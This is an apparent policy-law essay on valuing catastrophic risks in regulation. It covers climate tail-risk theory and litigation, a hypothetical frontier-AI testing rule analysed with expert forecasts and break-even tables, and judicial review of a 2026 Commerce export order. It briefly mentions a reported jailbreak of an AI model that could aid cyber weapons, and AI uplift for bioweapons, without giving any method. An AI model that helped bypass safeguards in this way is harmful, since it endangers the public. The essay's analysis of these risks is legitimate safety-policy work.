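| A ten-billionth left | 1 in 100 billion | 1.0% | 50% |

The expected loss of income levels off at 1%, because nobody can lose more than all of their income. But the share of income worth giving up to avoid the risk keeps rising towards 100%, so the answer depends on the choice of cut-off, and past data can't show which cut-off is right.

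Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. He made the total finite by capping the loss with something like a value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole, but then the result depends on the cap. He also concluded that, other things being equal, a risk-averse person should take a tail probability more seriously the more speculative it is. Regulators and judges usually assume the opposite, as OMB did in its 2023 warning about speculative effects and the plurality did in the benzene case.

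### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus objected that a fat tail makes the total infinite only if risk aversion is high enough. If each outcome in the illustration were a hundred times less likely than the one before, the share worth giving up would settle at about 9%. In a simplified version of the theorem, Nordhaus showed that risk aversion, measured by the elasticity, must be at least one plus the Pareto parameter, which is higher when the probability of disasters falls faster as they get worse. In the table above the parameter is 1, so an elasticity of 2 is just enough.

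Nordhaus estimated the parameter from falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. His estimate was 4.2 for declines of more than about 15% and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. If the parameter were 3, the theorem would require an elasticity of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence against an infinite loss, but it comes from countries that could trade with a functioning outside world. A global collapse could be different, and Weitzman's point was that little can be inferred about its probability from a record that does not include one.

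Nordhaus also doubted that the pain of a loss is unlimited. If it were, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. The 2023 Circular's formula for risk aversion has the same defect when losses are nearly total. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data to argue that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of argument, writing that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage, because nobody knows what such temperatures would do.

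Nordhaus's most useful point for regulators is that the theorem concerns the expected loss from a disaster and does not evaluate any policy. A rule's benefit is the amount by which it reduces that loss. If nothing could deflect the worst asteroids, even an infinite expected loss would not justify spending money on trying.

*Testing the dismal theorem* examined whether social cost of carbon estimates from three widely used models have tails so fat that the average is meaningless. The estimates from two of the models did not support Weitzman's dismal theorem. Those from the third supported it when the discount rate was low, and a wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support.

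Nordhaus is more convincing about infinity, and Weitzman about the importance of the cut-off. An agency can test how much the cut-off matters by repeating its analysis with rarer and rarer events, as Nordhaus suggested for earthquake codes, and checking whether the result stabilizes. In the $200 million example, suppose that a $10 trillion disaster is a tenth as likely as the $1 trillion one, and that a $100 trillion disaster, nearly a year of world output, is a hundredth as likely. If the rule halves all three risks, its yearly benefit on the agency's probabilities rises from $500 million to $1 billion and then to $1.5 billion as the larger disasters are included. On the industry's probabilities, it rises from $50 million to $100 million and then to $150 million, still less than the cost. A court would learn much more if the agency published all six numbers than if it published only a central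 estimate.

When an agency can't defend any probability, Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* proposes that it say so, summarize the credible evidence and compare scenarios. These would include unlikely catastrophes if the analysis had scientific support and was not pure conjecture. One suggested method, α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Under this method, the $200 million rule would pass if the agency gave the higher probability at least a third of the weight. The weight shows how cautious the agency is, but the agency would still have to explain why it chose that weight.

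### When zero is arbitrary

The government had no common price for carbon when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy standards for light trucks in 2006. NHTSA set them at the level where it estimated that the cost of saving more fuel would equal the benefit. It priced noise, congestion and energy security, but not carbon dioxide, whose value it called "too uncertain". States and environmental groups sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for them on this point in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008).

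NHTSA insisted that it had assigned *no* value to carbon, rather than a value of zero. The judges saw no difference, since the analysis didn't mention the benefit of cutting emissions in either numbers or words. Published estimates varied, but the judges said the value was "certainly not zero", and the agency's lawyer conceded that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon. Several commenters and a National Academy of Sciences committee had all recommended $50 per ton of carbon, equivalent to $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide.

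The Ninth Circuit also found NHTSA inconsistent because the agency had priced other uncertain benefits. The omission mattered because, by commenters' calculations, a $50 price could raise the 2011 target by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, and the standards rose by only 1.5 miles per gallon over the whole period. The court ordered the agency to include a dollar value but didn't choose one.

This reasoning helps defenders of tail-risk rules when the credible estimates exclude zero. In the $200 million example, those estimates put the yearly benefit between $50 million and $500 million, so an agency that entered zero would be outside the range. But suppose half the experts thought the disaster impossible and half put its yearly probability at 1 in 1,000. The range would then begin at zero, and the court's main argument would no longer apply directly. Zero would still be a poor estimate, because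 the average benefit would be $250 million a year.

Opponents of a repeal would also need to put evidence, not just their concerns, into the record. NHTSA relied on an earlier case in which the EPA had declined to consider recycling as a way to cut pollution from an incinerator. The court distinguished that case because the challengers had offered "no hard evidence" of a benefit, whereas the groups suing NHTSA had submitted peer-reviewed estimates.

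### An imperfect estimate upheld

Refrigerator makers challenged the social cost of carbon that the Department of Energy had used to help justify efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. In *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy* (2016), the Seventh Circuit held that the department could count climate benefits under a statute about the need to conserve energy, and that its estimate of the social cost of carbon was not arbitrary.

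The Chamber of Commerce had complained that nobody knew who had worked on the estimate, that the models' inputs had not been peer reviewed, and that the damage functions were arbitrary. The department didn't answer each point, but it acknowledged the estimate's limits, cited supporting comments and earlier government reports, and explained why it could still use the figure. The court was generous to accept such a general reply. Other courts may not, especially the Fifth Circuit after its decision on share purchases.

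The manufacturers also called it unfair to compare thirty years of costs with centuries of benefits. The department replied that it had compared the cost of cutting each year's emissions with all the later harm those emissions would have caused. That is the right comparison for any precaution whose costs come long before its benefits.

The manufacturers also objected that the department had compared worldwide benefits with national costs. The court found this reasonable because carbon emitted in the United States affects the climate everywhere, and the manufacturers had identified no foreign costs that the department should have added. The issue could decide a tail-risk case. If only a quarter of the $1 trillion loss fell on Americans, counting only domestic harm would reduce the agency's estimate of the rule's benefit from $500 million to $125 million, which is less than its $200 million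 cost. In 2020 a federal district court in California went further than the Seventh Circuit. It rejected the Interior Department's repeal of limits on methane waste, partly because the department had counted only domestic climate damage.

Two groups of states, led by Missouri and Louisiana, sued over the Biden administration's estimates in 2021, before any agency had used them in a particular rule. A trial judge in Louisiana blocked the estimates in February 2022, but the Fifth Circuit suspended that order a month later. The Eighth Circuit in 2022 and the Fifth Circuit in 2023 held that the states lacked standing, because any injury depended on how agencies might later use the estimates. Opponents of an official catastrophe estimate would therefore probably have to wait for a rule that relied on it before suing, and supporters would face the same obstacle if the White House withdrew the estimate.

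### What replaced the figure

On the first day of his second term, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the revived working group and withdrew its estimates. It also directed the EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from all federal permitting and regulation. In May 2025, OMB issued guidance telling agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it. If one did, agencies were to do only the minimum required and count only domestic effects. The EPA's analysis of its 2026 mercury repeal put no dollar value on climate damage, which fits this guidance.

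This is very close to what the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2008. Agencies now have even less reason to call the harm immeasurable, because the government spent more than a decade measuring it. A low figure with a stated reason would be easier to defend than no figure. But the Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind the D.C. Circuit, which hears most challenges to national air pollution rules. It also concerned an agency that had used cost-benefit analysis to set its standard. If an agency repeals a rule because it believes it has no legal power to regulate, the price of carbon may not matter.

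The EPA took that course with its largest climate repeal. In 2009 it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which required it to regulate emissions from new vehicles. In August 2025 it proposed to rescind the finding, arguing in part that climate science was too uncertain to support it. The proposal relied on a report by the Energy Department's Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the department chose to question the conventional view. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the group had violated the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

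The final repeal, published on February 18, 2026, rests on other grounds. The EPA now maintains that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, that American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. Since courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave, the lawsuits may not settle whether uncertainty could have justified the repeal. Older decisions suggest that the repeal would have been difficult to justify that way. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that uncertainty could excuse the EPA from deciding whether greenhouse gases endanger the public only if it was so profound that the agency could not make a reasoned judgment.

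The argument that vehicles emit too little to matter also treats a harm as zero. Preventing 10 million tons of emissions would change the world's temperature too little for anyone to detect, but at $51 a ton it would be worth $510 million, because the tiny change affects billions of people for centuries. Nobody could observe the $200 million rule reducing the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 either. An agency that dismisses every undetectable improvement could never justify reducing a large risk in small steps.

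According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), the EPA also argues that it must consider the cost and effectiveness of regulation before it finds a danger, which it did not do in 2009. That would extend *Michigan* to a provision that doesn't contain the word "appropriate". The provision's test is whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, and the cost of preventing a danger doesn't make it smaller. If the courts instead accept the EPA's narrow reading of its authority, later administrations could not use the Act to regulate greenhouse gases, however high the estimated damage.

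Health and environmental groups sued on the day the EPA published the repeal. A coalition that includes 24 states, ten cities and five counties sued on March 19, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). In April both sets of challengers asked the EPA to reconsider because it had relied on analysis it produced after public comment closed. On July 29 many of them asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case for thirty days. In their motion, they object that the EPA's case for futility rests on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), which defends the repeal, quotes this passage. The EPA made a similar mistake in the asbestos case, when it added exposure estimates after the hearings. By mid-August the court had not scheduled arguments on the merits,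 according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog that opposes climate regulation.

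## A frontier AI rule: building the expected-value case

Agencies had an official price for climate damage that they could multiply by tons of carbon, but nothing similar exists for catastrophes caused by AI. Phillips-Robins noted in 2022 that no public cost-benefit analysis of a regulation had tried to value protection against hostile or misaligned AI. An agency regulating frontier AI would therefore have to build its own estimate.

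Suppose Congress has authorized a federal department to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. The department proposes a rule under which they must test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They must also protect their models from theft and keep plans for detecting, reporting and containing serious incidents. About ten developers would spend $200 million each, so the rule would cost $2 billion a year. Its benefit is

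yearly benefit = baseline probability × share of the risk removed × loss.

The department can calculate the loss once it has chosen a disaster to analyze. It has forecasts of the baseline probability, but they vary widely. It has very little evidence about what share of the risk this rule would remove.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The most useful forecasts concern a specific disaster in a specific year. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median expert's answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A group of 22 generalist forecasters with strong records gave similar answers.

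OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, though most participants hadn't expected AI to do so until after 2030. The department could therefore argue that 1.5% is now the relevant figure, and that AI accounts for 1.2 percentage points of it. An opponent could reply that if AI passed the test so early, the test may be a weaker sign of danger than the experts assumed.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to estimate a similar increase in the annual chance of an epidemic started by one person acting alone, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The model assumes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The increase amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which the paper values at about $100 billion. A rule costing $2 billion would break even by preventing 2% of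 that harm, but only if the assumption about graduates is right.

Broader surveys produce higher probabilities that are harder to use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who were shown one another's reasoning between its three rounds. On average, the experts who rated dangerous AI capabilities gave a 21.5% chance that these would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions, and a 12% chance with practical, cost-effective precautions. If the risk is constant over the five years, the yearly chances are about 4.7% and 2.5%, so the precautions remove about 2.2 percentage points a year.

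The value of that reduction depends on the kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to society. The reduction is worth $2.2 billion a year if the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and more than $300 billion a year if it would kill a million Americans. The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, which may have raised the estimates, since people tend to study dangers they take seriously. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

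Estimates of the risk of human extinction vary even more. The best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 before most of the recent progress, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. The question had no time limit, so converting the answers into a yearly probability requires assuming one. A 5% risk spread over 20 years is about 1 in 390 a year, but over 200 years it is about 1 in 3,900.

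Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in a tournament published in 2023 put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Kauk notes that skilled forecasters' and subject experts' estimates of such risks differed by roughly a factor of ten.

Kauk also asked 241 AI models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10%. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' did, but 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The department shouldn't treat these answers as independent evidence, because the models have probably learned them from published human opinions.

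A more promising approach is to divide a disaster into steps, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactor accidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes asking experts how much AI helps at each step of a scenario and how confident they are. Experts may find it easier to judge whether AI helps someone write malicious code than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But reactor engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, while *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking AI risk estimates against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

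### From forecasts to a benefit estimate

The best evidence on the share of the risk removed also comes from the epidemic forecasts. Experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. The safeguards included measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and the department's rule might encourage those measures. But they also included a legal duty for synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders, which the rule doesn't contain.

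The department must also decide whose deaths to count. The 100,000 victims in the forecasts could live anywhere. If only a fifth were American and the department counted only domestic harm, the loss would fall from $1.42 trillion to $284 billion, using the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life.

The department might arrive at estimates like these:

| | Low | Central | High |
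|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of the disaster because of AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| Share of that risk removed | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| American deaths | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Loss | $284 billion | $1.42 trillion | $14.2 trillion |
| Yearly benefit | $14 million | $2.8 billion | $114 billion |

In the central case, the rule's benefits exceed its costs by $840 million a year. The central probability is slightly below the 1.2 percentage points that the median expert attributed to AI. The 20% figure is a judgment, and halving it would reduce the benefit to $1.4 billion, less than the rule's cost.

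The high estimate is 8,000 times the low one. That exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because few people would choose the lowest or highest value for all three terms. But even if everyone accepted the central probability and loss, the low and high shares would put the benefits at $710 million and $5.7 billion, respectively. Better forecasts of disaster wouldn't settle whether the rule is worthwhile unless the department also learned how well testing and security work.

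The comparison should begin with what developers would do without the rule. If they already do most of the required testing voluntarily, the rule adds less than $2 billion in costs, but it also adds less protection. The department can't count voluntary precautions as benefits of the rule while leaving out their cost.

### Break-even analysis and the airport scanners

An agency that can't defend a probability can use break-even analysis instead. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did so for airport body scanners, which can find explosives that metal detectors miss. It began installing them in 2008, and in 2011 the D.C. Circuit ordered it to take public comment on their use.

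When TSA proposed a rule on airport body scanners in 2013, many commenters complained that the agency hadn't quantified the benefits. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), commenting for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited studies finding that the scanners reduced risk far too little to justify their cost. They also argued that TSA could publish a risk analysis without revealing secrets.

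TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the final rule, still contained no estimate of how much the scanners reduced the chance of an attack. TSA explained that rare, severe events are difficult to measure, and it kept its own risk analysis classified. But it added a break-even analysis covering bombings of five types of aircraft. It valued each death at $9.1 million, then added the cost of the plane and the emergency response:

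| Aircraft | Cost of a successful bombing | Scanners break even if they prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | $4.8 billion | One bombing every 23.5 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2.8 billion | One every 13.6 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1.4 billion | One every 7 years |
| Airbus A320 | $1.3 billion | One every 6.4 years |
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.1 billion | One every 5.25 years |

These figures come from dividing each loss by the scanners' yearly cost of about $205 million. They leave out wider economic damage, such as the effect of people being afraid to fly, so the scanners could break even by preventing fewer attacks.

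TSA didn't compare these frequencies with an estimate of how many bombings the scanners would prevent. Without that comparison, a break-even analysis shows what must be true for a rule's benefits to cover its costs, but provides no evidence that it is true. Critics pointed out that no attack from an American airport had succeeded since 2001, even before the scanners were introduced. TSA replied that the absence of attacks supported its case, because the scanners might be deterring terrorists. Neither argument is strong, because if attacks are rare enough, a long period without one is likely whether or not the scanners deter terrorists.

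Some commenters argued that the scanners would persuade people to drive instead of fly, causing as many as 500 additional road deaths a year. At $9.1 million each, those deaths would cost $4.6 billion, or 22 times as much as the scanners. TSA answered that it had seen no credible evidence that scanners reduced air travel. It had a weaker answer to the objection that terrorists would simply choose other targets, which was that the existence of those targets didn't relieve it of its duty to protect aviation. That may justify TSA's choice of mission, but the scanners don't avert an attack if it moves from a plane to a train station.

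The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that opposes much regulation, and others challenged the rule. The D.C. Circuit rejected their arguments in a short, unpublished decision, *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017). It found that TSA had adequately answered the objections, including the one about driving, and deferred to the agency on national security. The judges didn't discuss the break-even figures. TSA bore 98% of the scanners' cost, so the case offers limited support for a rule that makes private companies pay.

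### How much the AI rule would have to achieve

The same method gives the following results for the $2 billion AI rule. In the last column, the rule removes a fifth of the risk.

| Disaster | Loss | Reduction needed | Baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion incident | $1 billion | Two incidents a year | Ten incidents a year |
| $100 billion cyberattack | $100 billion | 1 in 50 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
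| 100,000 American deaths | $1.42 trillion | 1 in 710 a year | 1 in 142 a year |
| 1 million American deaths | $14.2 trillion | 1 in 7,100 a year | 1 in 1,420 a year |
| Death of all 340 million Americans | $4.8 quadrillion | 1 in 2.4 million a year | 1 in 480,000 a year |

The department could check the $1 billion row against experience. If AI were causing ten such incidents a year, there would be records of them, and the department could justify the rule much as it would justify a car safety standard. If AI were causing one every few years, incidents of this size would contribute little to the rule's benefit.

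For an event that kills 100,000 people, the result depends on which forecast is used. The required baseline of 1 in 142, or about 0.7% a year, lies between the 0.3% that experts forecast without advanced AI capabilities and the 1.5% they forecast with them. The safeguards in the epidemic study lowered the risk by 0.85 percentage points, and the rule would break even with about a sixth of that reduction. If only a fifth of the victims were American and the department ignored the others, the rule would need about five-sixths of it.

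Almost any published estimate of extinction risk is high enough for the rule's expected benefits to exceed its cost. Spread evenly over a century, a 3% risk is about 3 in 10,000 a year. The rule would cover its cost if it reduced that risk by about one part in 700, and a reduction of one fifth would be worth about $290 billion a year. No study of testing or security could distinguish a reduction of one part in 700 from none. The department could therefore use the same calculation to defend a useless rule, as long as nobody could prove it had no effect.

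An agency can therefore change the result by choosing a different disaster to analyze. Moving from 100,000 deaths to 340 million makes the break-even probability 3,400 times smaller, without any new evidence about AI. The department should analyze several sizes of disaster, assign each a probability, and show how much of the total benefit comes from each. Readers could then see whether the case depends on the most extreme outcome, as it can with fat-tailed climate damage.

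The value of a statistical life is a poor guide to losses on this scale, partly because American agencies base it mainly on how much more employers pay for dangerous work. A worker who accepts higher pay for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death can expect family, friends and country to survive. At $14.2 million per life, removing a 1% yearly risk of extinction would be worth $142,000 a year to each American, well above annual output per person, which is about $86,000. The department therefore shouldn't present the $4.8 quadrillion loss as a measurement.

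### Two economic cases for spending more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. Their calculation doesn't rely on the lives of people not yet born, which many voters would give little weight. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over a century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war.

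They then consider a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. Discounting that total at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At that reduction, with each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

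The assumptions about money are cautious, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction is a judgment. The package would fail a cost-benefit test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, and the AI measures listed are mostly research. The result supports public spending on a range of catastrophes, but it provides little evidence about whether a mandatory testing rule would work.

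The evidence for the pandemic measures is firmer. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than the measures cost, and it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. The department's case would be stronger if it could show that its rule also prevented ordinary fraud or cyberattacks.

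The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a society that faces a one-time risk of extinction after about ten years and can spend part of its income to reduce it. In his baseline case:

- the risk is 1% if society spends nothing
- no amount of spending can remove more than half of it
- spending one full year's national output would eliminate half of the removable part
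- a life is worth $10 million.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing. His approximation shows why. Spending is worthwhile only if

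(share of removable risk eliminated by one year's output) × (years of spending) × (value of removing that risk, in years of output) > 1.

In the baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and even the first dollar spent would yield less than a dollar of benefit.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't name the right amount, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of national output is more than $310 billion, about 155 times the cost of the department's rule. But a low relative cost doesn't by itself make the rule worthwhile. Jones assumes a relationship between spending and safety, and has no data on whether it holds for AI. He includes the possibility that precautions barely work, and the resulting zeros belong to his findings as much as the 8.1% average does.

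### Costs beyond compliance

The $2 billion covers staff, computing time, security equipment and outside testers. A complete analysis would also include what the public loses if the rule delays useful products. If new AI models add 1% to national output every year, or about $300 billion, delaying each improvement by one day would lower output by about $820 million a year. That would eliminate nearly all of the rule's $840 million net benefit in the central case. A one-week delay would cost $5.8 billion a year, almost three times the cost of compliance.

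Those figures depend on an assumed contribution from AI. Testing needn't delay a release if developers do it while they finish a model, and security measures may not cause any delay. But the department couldn't reasonably assume that there would be no delay, and opponents could fairly ask it to consider lost benefits as imaginatively as it considers disasters.

Some of the losses would be medical. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures as well as consumer goods. At $14.2 million per life, 59 additional deaths a year from slower medical progress would cancel the central net benefit. The department should look for evidence of such delays in drug development and other uses, rather than dismiss the delays because nobody can identify the patients in advance.

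In a 2024 paper on AI, growth and extinction, Jones asked how much risk people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. An extension of the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* lets the economy grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. Both versions concern whether to deploy advanced AI at all. The department's rule would at most delay deployment, so the rule's cost is the value lost to the delay, not the whole value of the technology.

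The rule could also increase catastrophic risk. Developers might move work to countries without similar rules, or customers might switch to less careful competitors the rule doesn't cover. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefits go to society. A binding rule can reduce that problem among American companies but not between them and foreign rivals.

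Suppose that developers covered by the rule account for 0.8 percentage points of the central 1-in-100 yearly risk, and other developers account for 0.2. If the rule removes a quarter of the covered developers' risk, the total falls by 0.2 points, as in the central case. If work also shifts to the other developers and raises their risk by 30%, the net reduction is 0.14 points, almost exactly the break-even level. If their risk doubles, the net reduction is zero, and with any larger increase the rule makes a catastrophe more likely.

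TSA could reasonably reply to the argument about driving that nobody had shown that scanners made travelers drive instead of fly. The department would need better evidence on whether its rule would push work abroad, because developers can move some of it to foreign data centers more easily than most travelers can replace a flight. It could reduce the problem by applying the rule to any model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it, but that wouldn't stop someone from stealing or misusing a model that never entered the American market.

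### Whether the probabilities mean anything

All these calculations assume that a number like 1 in 100 expresses real knowledge. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King reject that assumption. Phillips-Robins quotes their view that putting a probability on a catastrophic pandemic, a nuclear war or "our subjection to robots" only deceives people. They recommend reasoning about such events through stories instead. John Maynard Keynes similarly wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for assigning a probability to a European war or to the price of copper twenty years later, a condition decision theorists call deep uncertainty.

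A political scientist could probably be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but the philosopher Jon Elster doubted that anyone would act on it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is open to the same objection, because most people can produce a percentage whether or not they have evidence for it.

Phillips-Robins replies that officials can't avoid relying on probabilities when they make decisions. Following an argument by the economist Milton Friedman, he points out that people who decline to estimate the risk of a terrorist attack on the subway still decide whether to ride it. A department that rejects the $2 billion rule is acting as if the rule's benefit were below $2 billion. For a disaster that kills 100,000 Americans, that means acting as if the rule lowered the yearly probability by less than 1 in 710. The department's judgment is harder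 to criticize if it refuses to write that number down.

This argument shows that every decision implies a limit on the probability, but it doesn't show that anyone has good evidence of what the probability is. Someone who refuses to ride the subway, for example, may be acting on nerves rather than evidence. Phillips-Robins accepts much of this objection. He thinks officials should distrust results that depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, and should always be able to support the numbers with a plausible explanation in words. He also rejects the main alternative, the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against extreme threats even when they can't estimate the probability. AI might help to cure the worst diseases or might cause a catastrophe, so the department can't decide whether to restrict it just by trying to avoid the worst outcome.

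The legal scholar Daniel Farber proposes a middle course in the Legal Planet piece mentioned earlier. An agency that can't defend a probability would say so and compare scientifically credible scenarios. Farber adapted part of the wording from the rules for environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know how to apply.

Kay and King are right about the extinction estimates, where the middle 90% of expert answers runs from 0% to 70% and the question doesn't specify a period. Their objection is weaker for an epidemic in a particular year, because experts can consider each step, from obtaining a virus to releasing it, and later evidence can change their estimates. Farber's approach allows the department to base its main case on the epidemic, with a range of probabilities, and describe extinction as a scenario, with the break-even figure of 1 in 2.4 million but no estimated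 benefit. That would remove hundreds of billions of dollars from the estimated benefits, and the rule would only narrowly pass in the central case.

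## The frontier AI rule before a reviewing court

Suppose the department adopts its $2 billion rule, relying on its central estimate of $2.8 billion a year in benefits, and a developer sues. Before examining that estimate, the judges would have to decide whether they could review the rule and whether Congress had authorized it.

### Which AI controls a court can review

The rule itself would be easy to challenge in court. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue over a final agency action that injures them, unless another statute rules out review or the law leaves the decision entirely to the agency. A developer facing costs of $200 million a year could clearly sue. A company founded years after the rule was issued might be able to sue too, because the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post* (2024) that the usual six-year time limit starts when a rule first injures the plaintiff. May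 (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement*, lists the decision among the most significant recent developments in the field.

Export controls largely escape this kind of review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts these controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment and judicial review. Commerce therefore doesn't have to publish a proposal, answer objections or satisfy a court that its choice was not arbitrary.

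A company can still argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers), but that is very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to bar it from receiving American exports over alleged forced labor. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit wrote that a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". A routine mistake in reading the statute isn't enough. He also gave the agency extra deference because the case involved national security.

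Katsas also doubted that a company could win by showing that Commerce had broken its own regulations. MetLife won partly because the financial stability council had departed from its own guidance, but a similar argument would probably fail against an export control. Similarly, *Contrary to National Security* suggests that FedEx's objection to being held liable for unknowingly carrying restricted items, which failed as an ultra vires claim, might have done better under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

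The statutory exemption matters more here than whether the rule concerns national security. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a drone maker argued that the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company without enough evidence or explanation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the listing, affirmed part of the lower court's ruling for the government, reversed part and sent the case back. Donohue (2026) finds that courts are increasingly unwilling to defer to the government on matters related to national security.

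### The June 2026 order and the voluntary framework

On June 12, 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company. Such letters aren't new, but an analysis in Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

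The government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could help someone build a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and also present in other public models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Under *State Farm*, a court would have asked what evidence supported the government's account and why it treated similar models differently, but neither question would have mattered much in an ultra vires case.

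Commerce's legal theory had weaknesses too. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals. It also questions whether using a model counts as exporting it, since a user receives answers, not the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could respond that rivals can use distillation, which copies a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions.

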